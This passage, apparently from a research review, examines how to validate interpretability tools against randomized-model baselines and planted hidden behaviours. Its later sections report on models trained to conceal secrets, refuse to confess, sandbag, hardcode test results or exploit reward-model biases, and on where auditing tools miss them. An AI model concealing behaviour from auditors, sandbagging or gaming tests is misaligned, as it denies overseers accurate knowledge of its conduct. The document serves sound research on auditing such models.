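This repair still depends on a labeller, because somebody has to choose the facts and training changes the model until its activations match the labels. For those facts, the label describes the activation because the researcher trained the model that way. The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, where the probes did no better than on an ordinary model (0.66 against 0.70), so the repair doesn't help an auditor who is worried about a motive that nobody thought to include. Dingeto also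 found that altering the activations at that layer barely affected the model's behaviour, so a fact can be easy to read there without the model using it.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers had already tried to find a model's knowledge without labels several years before NLAs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", and trained a probe on the activations of both. Only one of the statements can be true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the probe should be confident about which is which. Write $p^+$ for the probability that the "Yes" version is true and $p^-$ for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

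$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Training doesn't use the correct answers, so a labeller's mistakes can't affect it. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

But other properties besides truth have this structure. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can give a loss of zero. Let $f$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and set $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

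The loss therefore can't explain why a probe would find truth, and the property it finds depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a line to film reviews saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, regardless of its content. Probes trained without labels on these reviews tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment.

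## What does running the tool on a randomized model show?

In a *randomized-model baseline*, the researcher replaces the target model's weights with random numbers, keeps the text, labels and scoring the same, and runs the tool again. The randomized network has learned nothing about film reviews or about Alice, so if the tool produces equally convincing descriptions of both networks, those descriptions can't be about anything the trained network learned.

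A tool run on a randomized model usually scores better than chance, because a random network still turns different texts into different activations. This baseline score measures how well the tool can do with the text, the labels and its own knowledge. Only the part of the trained model's score above this baseline can come from that model's training.

### Saliency maps that survive randomization

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. The researchers took Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and randomized its layers block by block, starting at the output. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps throughout, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. The maps did change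 for the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score.

With some other methods, the change was easy to miss. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $S$ is the classifier's score, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the gradient is. The shape of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the model. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, no longer matched those in the original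 map.

An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced images that looked much like the maps from Guided Backpropagation. Most people would expect a classifier to use a bird's outline, so they would probably find such a map convincing.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The method seems to recover part of the input, much as text inversion does with a prompt.

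### Control tasks for probes

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, which has little to do with the target model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example, and "ran" always as an adjective. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

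$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real task} - \text{accuracy on control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to limit such a probe, did not reliably help.

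The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural network often tagged "Systems" as a plural name, while the linear probe usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network combined two separate pieces of information, that the word looks plural and that it belongs to a name. If so, the probe inferred the label from other information in the activation, as an oracle might infer that a user is Irish.

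Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. On the real task, a linear probe was 96.3% accurate with this network and 96.6% accurate with ELMo's second layer. But the probe learned the random tags with about 76% accuracy on the untrained network and 65% on ELMo, which suggests that individual words are harder to identify in ELMo's second layer. To do as well on the real task, the probe must have relied more on something ELMo had learned about grammar. Comparing only the real-task accuracies would make the second layer seem to add almost nothing.

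An activation oracle has far more capacity than any of these probes and could probably learn arbitrary labels well, so its accuracy on its training tasks is weak evidence about the target model. Accuracy on new tasks is harder to explain by memorisation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that identified languages with 92.5% accuracy and told singular from plural with 84.1% accuracy, though it was trained on neither task. Guessing would give 50%. But the oracle could do both tasks by recovering a few words of the text, and a random network might preserve enough of it for that.

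### Readable features in a random transformer

The largest test of this kind on language models examined sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. It learns without labels, but a language model then writes a description of each latent based only on the texts that activate it most.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

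| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Randomized throughout | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix preserved |
| Randomized except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

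To score each description, they gave Llama-3.1-70B the description and some texts with certain tokens marked. The model had to use the description to identify the texts in which the marked tokens had activated the latent. The AUROC on this task is the "auto-interpretability" score, which researchers often use to measure how good a sparse autoencoder is.

On the largest model, results for the trained version and all three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomized versions did worse than the trained one, but the gap was narrower in larger models. Training some autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results. The randomized versions also resembled the trained one on common measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

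One latent in a randomized network responded to the word "small", and Llama described it as responding to adjectives of size. The description is accurate enough to score well, but a good score requires only that the network give "small" roughly the same activation each time. The noise control breaks this link between a token and its vector, which is probably why it scored so badly.

Other descriptions came more from the labeller than from the latent. One latent in a fully randomized network responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama, the labeller, described the latent as responding to "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". People had found patterns just as readily in random directions in BERT.

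Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a random network has readable latents at all. Suppose the vector for a token is already a sum of a few meaningful directions $d_k$ with strengths $z_k$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_k z_k d_k = \sum_k z_k (W d_k)$$

The result is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. The directions have changed, but an autoencoder trained on the result can find the new ones. Real networks are not purely linear, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers may even make activations sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in a transformer.

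They did find a measure that separates the versions. For each latent, they calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation falls on each token $t$, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and a good auto-interpretability score, which means they responded to many words that fit one description. In the randomized versions, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers.

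Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score can't show that sparse autoencoders succeed on trained models. They don't conclude that the autoencoders fail. They also cite a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that the score did distinguish trained from random transformers when the transformers had a single layer.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the tool instead of the model, leaving parts of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. When a classifier could use the five most helpful latents, these partly random autoencoders scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones. So a good result may not require a trained model or a fully trained tool, depending on how the researcher measures it.

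### A significance test with random copies

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research produces similar results, and proposes testing each finding against findings from many random networks.

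The researcher first chooses a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and measures it on the trained model. They then make $B$ random copies, train a new probe on each, and measure the same statistic, $T_b$, every time. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the copies that do at least as well as the trained model. The added 1 counts the trained model itself. If training made no difference, the trained model would be just another draw from the same set, and it would come first out of $B + 1$ only once in $B + 1$ times.

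Suppose a probe for a yes/no property has an accuracy of 0.80 on the trained model. On 19 randomized copies, its accuracy averages 0.70 and never reaches 0.80, so $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one copy had reached 0.80, the p-value would have been $2/20 = 0.10$. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so the probe is 0.30 better than chance on the trained model. But it is also 0.20 better than chance on the randomized copies, which have learned nothing, so the effect of the model's training is 0.10.

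With 19 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.05 however large the gap is, so a researcher should report the gap as well. Testing many layers can also produce false positives, as in the salmon study. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and a researcher who tests each one at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about two to pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by 36 would fix this but requires 719 copies. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each copy's best layer also fixes it and needs only the original 19.

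*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests BERT against 100 randomized copies. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech gave distinguishable results only in the middle layers.

BERT's other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can find traces of that word even after the review passes through random layers. The test measures how much the trained layers add to what the words already provide, and for sentiment that amount was too small to detect.

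A third experiment found a clear effect of training. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. They compared the trained model with copies that had random layers but kept the trained token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and after passing through all the random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The token vectors already contained some information about geography, so keeping them in the random copies meant that the test measured only what the layers had learned. Randomizing the vectors too would have counted that information as part of the trained model's advantage.

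### Four controls for verbalizers

A verbalizer complicates the test because it is a trained language model, and randomizing its weights would leave it unable to write. Only the source of the activations can be randomized. There are several ways to do this, and they test different things.

| Design | What a good score would show | Done for oracles or NLAs? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new verbalizer on a random model's activations, with the same labels | The text, the labels and the verbalizer's knowledge are enough | Apparently not |
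| Apply the existing verbalizer to a random model | The readouts don't depend on what the target learned | Apparently not |
| Keep the target, but swap activations between prompts | The readouts don't depend on the particular activation | Yes |
| Keep the target, but remove its activations or replace them with noise | The verbalizer can answer from the question alone | Yes, with activations removed |

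Training a new verbalizer on the randomized model comes closest to what researchers do with probes. A random network has no representation of whether "The city of Paris is in Italy." is false, but its activation at the full stop may contain traces of "Paris" and "Italy". A verbalizer that could recover both words could use its own knowledge of geography to answer "No" when asked whether the sentence is true. If this verbalizer got 80% of such questions right and one trained on the trained model got 85%, only the five-point difference could reflect what the trained model learned.

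The comparison would not be quite fair, however. An oracle starts as a copy of the trained target, so it already works with activations in that model's format, but not with a random model's. Llama-3.1-70B did poorly at explaining a smaller model from its own family, which shows how much this mismatch can matter. The new oracle might need extra training to catch up. Compute is another obstacle, since training oracles for 19 random copies of Qwen3-8B, at ten hours each, would take 190 hours on an H100.

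The nearest published experiment removes the activation from the tool's input instead of randomizing the model. Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers to predict how inserting a different activation would change a target model's output. They then trained an explainer that saw the prompt and where the activation was inserted, but not the activation itself. It still predicted the exact outcome 59.9% of the time. When an explainer does see the activation, only its accuracy above that figure should therefore be attributed to having it.

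Applying the existing verbalizer to a random model would show which claims it makes regardless of what the target has learned. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracle's answers about censored topics came mostly from its own knowledge, and this test could help with that problem. If an oracle produced the same historical facts from a random network's activations, an auditor could not conclude from its answers that the target was withholding those facts.

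A milder version of this test uses trained models that lack the property. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether an NLA can name a word that training has planted in a model, and also counts how often it names that word when reading models with other planted words. Most words rarely came up by mistake, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the readouts from models unrelated to books. Even if the NLA mentioned "book" in every readout from the model trained on that word, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.4 = 2.5. The paper concludes that such generic words had inflated the success rate for the models trained on them.

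Swapping activations between prompts tests whether a readout depends on the activation it is supposed to describe. The target stays trained and produces every activation itself, which avoids the problem of foreign activations. Jo found an oracle's preference for "drive" by giving it activations from recipes and asking whether the model would recommend walking or driving.

Dingeto uses swapped activations to find out what counts as a low score for an NLA, measuring the cosine similarity between each activation rebuilt from a description and real activations that the description doesn't belong to. Activations from the same layer often have a lot in common, so the average for mismatched pairs can be well above zero. If it were 0.6, for example, a score of 0.8 for the correct pair would be much less impressive than it looks.

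NLAs can pass a swap test easily. In Denamganaï's test, the reconstructor picked the activation that matched a description from 40 options 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But the same descriptions had done little better than chance when compared with versions that contained one false claim, so passing a swap test doesn't show that a readout's details are true.

Replacing an activation with random noise removes nearly all information about the prompt. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a noise vector has almost no component along a "truth" or "deception" direction. An activation oracle also rescales whatever it receives, so it can't use length to distinguish noise from a real activation. If it still gives a confident answer, that answer must come from the question or from the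 oracle's learned tendencies.

Researchers can also corrupt the labels and leave the activations unchanged, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* did with Claude's false summaries. The false labels changed the autoencoder's reconstruction score almost as little as random weights change Guided Backpropagation's saliency maps.

### Why a random model is an imperfect comparison

A random network can preserve much of its input. In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from the output of an encoder with fixed random weights. Across three datasets and 28 ways of setting the weights, the encoder's output captured the broad structure of the images. They therefore recommend random networks as baselines, since a method that does no better than one has not shown that training matters. If a tool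 does equally well on a trained network and a random one, its result is not evidence of learning, but it may still describe the trained model correctly. For example, a tool that accurately reports a verb's tense might do equally well on both networks, because the tense is often visible in a single word.

A trained verbalizer may do badly on a random model only because the activations are unlike any it has seen. In that case, the failure gives no reason to trust its readouts of the trained model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with images. Researchers often test a saliency map by replacing the pixels it marks as important with something neutral, such as grey or noise, and checking whether the classifier's score falls. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left an image similar to those the classifier was trained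 on. The choice of replacement also changed which saliency method scored best.

How a researcher randomizes the weights matters for the same reason. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks whose random weights kept the mean and variance of the trained ones behaved more like the trained network than the network at initialization did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, including randomizing a single block, using a partly trained model, or randomly rotating the activations. Rotation would be a severe test of an existing oracle, because it would move every direction the oracle had learned to read, but a poor test of a new linear probe, which could learn rotated weights and do as well as before.

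Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn that researchers can overinterpret the test if they make it the main criterion for choosing or rejecting explanation methods. A method that produced a different meaningless picture for every set of weights would pass, because its output changes when the weights do. When a researcher randomizes a network from the top down, the lower layers still have their trained weights for most of the experiment, so even a good method might produce maps that stay partly the same.

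Beating the baseline also doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with two internal parts, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Random networks would rarely match either explanation, but each leaves out one of the two parts that determine the output.

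A tool that imitates its labeller could pass this test for a similar reason. In the 1,000 pirate conversations, a tool that detects traces of the instruction matches every label, while a tool that reports the model's state matches 95%. Suppose the traces are harder to find in a random network, so that the best tool for any of the 19 random copies matches only 70%. Both tools then get a p-value of 0.05, and the tool that detects the instruction beats the baseline by more, 30 points against 25.

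## Can these tools find behaviour that their labels never described?

A tool that repeats the labeller's guess can beat a random network, but it should fail on a behaviour that no labeller has described. Researchers can test this by planting a behaviour in a model, so that they know the right answer but the tool's labels don't contain it. If the tool names the behaviour, the information probably came from the model, unless the question revealed the answer or the tool made a lucky guess.

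Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers to rely on an artefact they had added to the images, such as a blurred background, and checked whether standard explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, like the blur. Some methods that highlight important pixels also pointed to an artefact when the classifier did not use it. Such explanations are therefore little use for finding a problem that nobody suspects, though they might help a user confirm a suspicion.

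### What a fair test needs

The planted behaviour should belong to a family absent from the tool's training. Suppose a tool was trained on models that talk like pirates, poets and lawyers. A model that talks like a cowboy is a new example, but the tool has already learned that the answer is always a way of talking. A model that gives wrong answers unless the user supplies a password is a much harder test.

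*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured performance on both new examples and new families of behaviour. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. With an adapter trained on seven families of planted behaviour, copies of Qwen3-14B correctly described new behaviours from those families 64.4% of the time. On the models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a separate collection with hidden behaviours, the rate levelled off at about 10%. The AuditBench models are also trained not to confess, so unfamiliar behaviour may not explain the whole gap. A test that held out only individual examples would not have shown this gap.

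The question should be neutral, and whoever interprets the tool's output should not know which behaviour the researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues evaluated their tools with and without giving the interpreter this information. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output and proposed ten possible behaviours without being told the right one. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the right one and judged whether the output was strong evidence for it.

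They point out that a judge who already knows about the behaviour has an easier task than an investigator who has to discover it. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder reported features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which someone who knew about the cheating could easily count as a success. But investigators who did not know about it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

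The test also needs clean models, with nothing planted in them. Suppose an investigator can submit ten guesses, and each has an independent 5% chance of matching the planted behaviour by luck. The chance that at least one matches is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Researchers could estimate this rate by running the same investigation on clean models and checking how often any guess matches the same list of behaviours.

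### Secret words, hidden instructions and the user's gender

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles, trained only on the original models, on copies that keep three kinds of secret.

In one test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT each gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without stating it. The oracle received activations from a prompt that demanded the word. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Although the oracle was usually wrong, this is good evidence that it extracted some information from the model, because a random guess would almost never be right.

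In another test, Llama-3.3-70B receives an ordinary request together with a hidden instruction in base64, a standard code that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction but doesn't reveal it. The oracle reported the instruction correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but the prompt contains this one in encoded form, so an oracle might recover the encoded text and decode it. The task is also only partly new, because it resembles the oracle's training questions about system prompts.

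The third secret is the user's gender. Each copy of Gemma learned to assume either that the user is a man or that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt doesn't reveal the user's gender, so the oracle probably read it from the model. But gender was one of the subjects in the oracle's training questions.

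An auditor might not need an oracle for some of these secrets. The best method without access to the model's internals made the model continue a turn that began with words like "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on only two of the three tests.

The results also depended on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions found 4.4% of the secret words when it received activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when it received a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an auditor without known answers use the whole prompt by default, which would have been the worse option here.

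### The traces that fine-tuning leaves

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on one subject or behaviour, leaves traces in a model's activations that simple tools can detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this as a limitation of their test models, because a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be less concentrated.

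A model trained on thousands of examples of risky financial advice may represent finance even while it writes a joke about a barista. A tool could pick up this trace of the training and name finance without detecting that the model gives bad advice. If the trace is strong, detecting it is weak evidence that the tool could find a subtler behaviour.

One remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, so that the model is less likely to represent the planted subject all the time. Ordinary conversations made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models. Karvonen and colleagues used 50% when they trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme sports.

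The oracle was given the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the first ten tokens of a request for a joke, and was asked only what was happening in the text. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuned model had been trained on, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

The oracle averaged a grade of about 2, the same as the activation difference lens, an earlier method that also compares the two models. A grade of 2 means the agent identified the general subject, such as medicine, but did not notice anything wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher grades were possible, because the added chat data had made most of the models behave well on other subjects. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to general questions at a significant rate (18%).

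But the models still gave bad advice on their own subject, and a guess that hinted at this could have earned a 3. A grade of 2 is about what we would expect if the tool could detect only a trace of finance or medicine. The chat data may have weakened that trace, but half of the training examples were about one subject.

### Natural language autoencoders on modified models

Two later papers tested NLAs on fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, from September 2026, ran its test on identical text with four base models and the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". A model's own secret word appeared in the readouts at 12% to 25% of tokens, and another model's word appeared at no more than 2.8%.

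Explaining every token is slow, so the paper also covers how to choose which ones an auditor should examine. Examining only the 5% of tokens selected by a ranking based on the structure of the conversation produced at least one relevant readout almost as often as examining all of them. But the researchers trained the ranking on labels from a model that had been told what to look for, and an auditor who doesn't know what the problem is could not make those labels.

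That model could also give misleading labels. In a dataset of attacks that try to extract an access code, the system prompt tells the target to protect the code. The labelling model could therefore label readouts as relevant to the threat even when nobody had attacked the target.

In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested NLAs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. The NLAs had learned only from ordinary activations. Even on neutral prompts that didn't ask for a secret, the readouts named the secret word for most of the 80 fine-tuned models.

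The secret word usually appeared most often in readouts of tokens before the user's message. The model processes these tokens the same way whatever the user asks, so an auditor could examine them without asking it anything. But this result also fits the concern about fine-tuning traces. If "moon" is prominent before the game has begun, the NLA may be detecting a permanent mark left by training rather than a decision to conceal the word.

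The researchers also tested the NLA on three models trained to give bad advice. The grades below use the same 1-to-5 scale as the earlier oracle test, but the base model is different. In the last column, the agent could send the models up to five prompts but had no information about their internals.

| Fine-tuning subject | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
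| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three tools did better on average than prompting, though the oracle's grade for medical advice was barely higher. The activation difference lens, which needs no training and therefore no labels, had the best average.

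The NLA's readouts typically began with the genre and format of a text, such as a "blog-style article tone". They mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, and the agent took the repeated descriptions of style for the main finding. The NLA probably learned this pattern from Claude's summaries, because the prompt for writing them asked for features of genre and style. The readouts often contained the relevant information, but the labeller's idea of a useful description seems to have made the result worse.

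The paper then trained NLAs further, with a reward for naming the secret words of six models. On seven models with other secret words, Qwen2.5-7B's NLA improved from 9.2% to 35.8% at naming the word, and it rarely named the wrong model's word. But it got worse at the closely related task of describing the concealment, which the extra labels didn't cover. Its rate of using words such as "hint" and "secret" fell by an average of 9 percentage points, and by 56 at one token. Claude supplied the list of these words, so the exact figures depend on its choices. With the same training, Gemma-3-12B's NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0% at naming the word, and it mentioned concealment more often.

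### AuditBench

Secret words are convenient for testing but aren't much like the behaviours that worry auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a more realistic set of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described how evaluators had discovered it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

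The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised the rate to 58.0% without access to the model's internals.

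Activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals, and they sometimes helped a lot. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. In the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour once in 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 times with an oracle. The oracle's original labels had not described a bias like this.

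Yet the benefit depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. With the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or alter internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but made almost no difference on models trained from demonstrations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones.

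One possible reason is that the training documents described the models' behaviour. A tool that turns activations into words might recover part of a description more easily than it could infer a tendency from examples. Raw text completion, which could prompt the document-trained models to write something like their training documents, found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on those models, which fits this explanation. Both results would then reflect how the behaviour was planted more than the tool's ability to find hidden behaviour.

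The oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, which also limited what it could find. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that use internals helped to find it. General prompts don't feature Anthropic researchers, so their activations may contain no sign of this behaviour. When another tool made the model write the user's messages, the model made up users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

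AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses. The investigator gets full credit for one correct guess out of ten, and some behaviours, such as flattery, are plausible guesses for almost any chatbot. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the original model's quirks, so a guess that counts as wrong may describe a real quirk. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how likely a given guess is to be correct.

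### Introspection adapters and false alarms

Shenoy and colleagues built introspection adapters for the same kind of audit. The researchers attach an adapter to the model they are examining and ask that model about itself, for example whether it has any unusual characteristics. The adapter doesn't receive activations as input.

To train an adapter, the researchers first planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. Each label was a sentence in which the model described the planted behaviour, and a single adapter learned to produce the right sentence for every copy. Further training taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. These labels have a firmer basis than o1's guesses about a pirate, because the researchers had trained the model to behave as they described. Some copies with rare behaviours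 never displayed them in testing, but removing those copies from the adapter's training made no clear difference.

On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of its attempts. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses internals. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for raw text completion. However, the adapter was trained on other behaviours, so its success shows that it can generalise beyond the sentences in its labels.

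The adapter also did well on models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Its training included no encrypted text and no models trained to stop refusing. A second model summarised the adapter's answers into five guesses, and one of them was correct in 57.8% of runs. But the adapter's answers mentioned only that the model complied with harmful requests, not the cipher.

False alarms are a serious weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, with nothing planted in it, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training data. An auditor would have received specific reports of things the model does not do.

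The adapter made similar mistakes on two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests. An adapter trained on other sandbagging models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its responses about these two, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so a single report should raise the estimated probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only 19%. The comparison is also uncertain because the researchers had no harmless Llama 70B models as controls.

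The details of these reports were also usually wrong. In a typical one, the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. Neither the subject nor the password matched the real behaviour, but passwords were common in the adapter's training examples. The adapter seems to have detected something like sandbagging and then described it in terms from its training labels.

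The mixture of labels also affected which behaviours the adapter reported. Adding a family of harmless role-plays to the training data reduced the adapter's rate of correct reports on AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught it not to predict harmful behaviour.

In a real audit, the behaviour may already be in the model before anyone trains the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench behaviours that the adapter had never learned to report. The adapter described them in 22% and 26% of responses when they were added to the model after its training, but in only 8% and 10% when the model already had them during that training. It still detected some behaviour, whereas the models' responses disclosed nothing without it. Bersia and Gaintseva found a similar blind spot in oracles trained on models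 that already had a secret.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had read invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

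Earlier audits of this model had succeeded only with access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained an NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original experiment.

The auditor could find the hidden motive using only the NLA and chats with the model. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found readouts that described this as a known reward-model bias. Some readouts in a separate check named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

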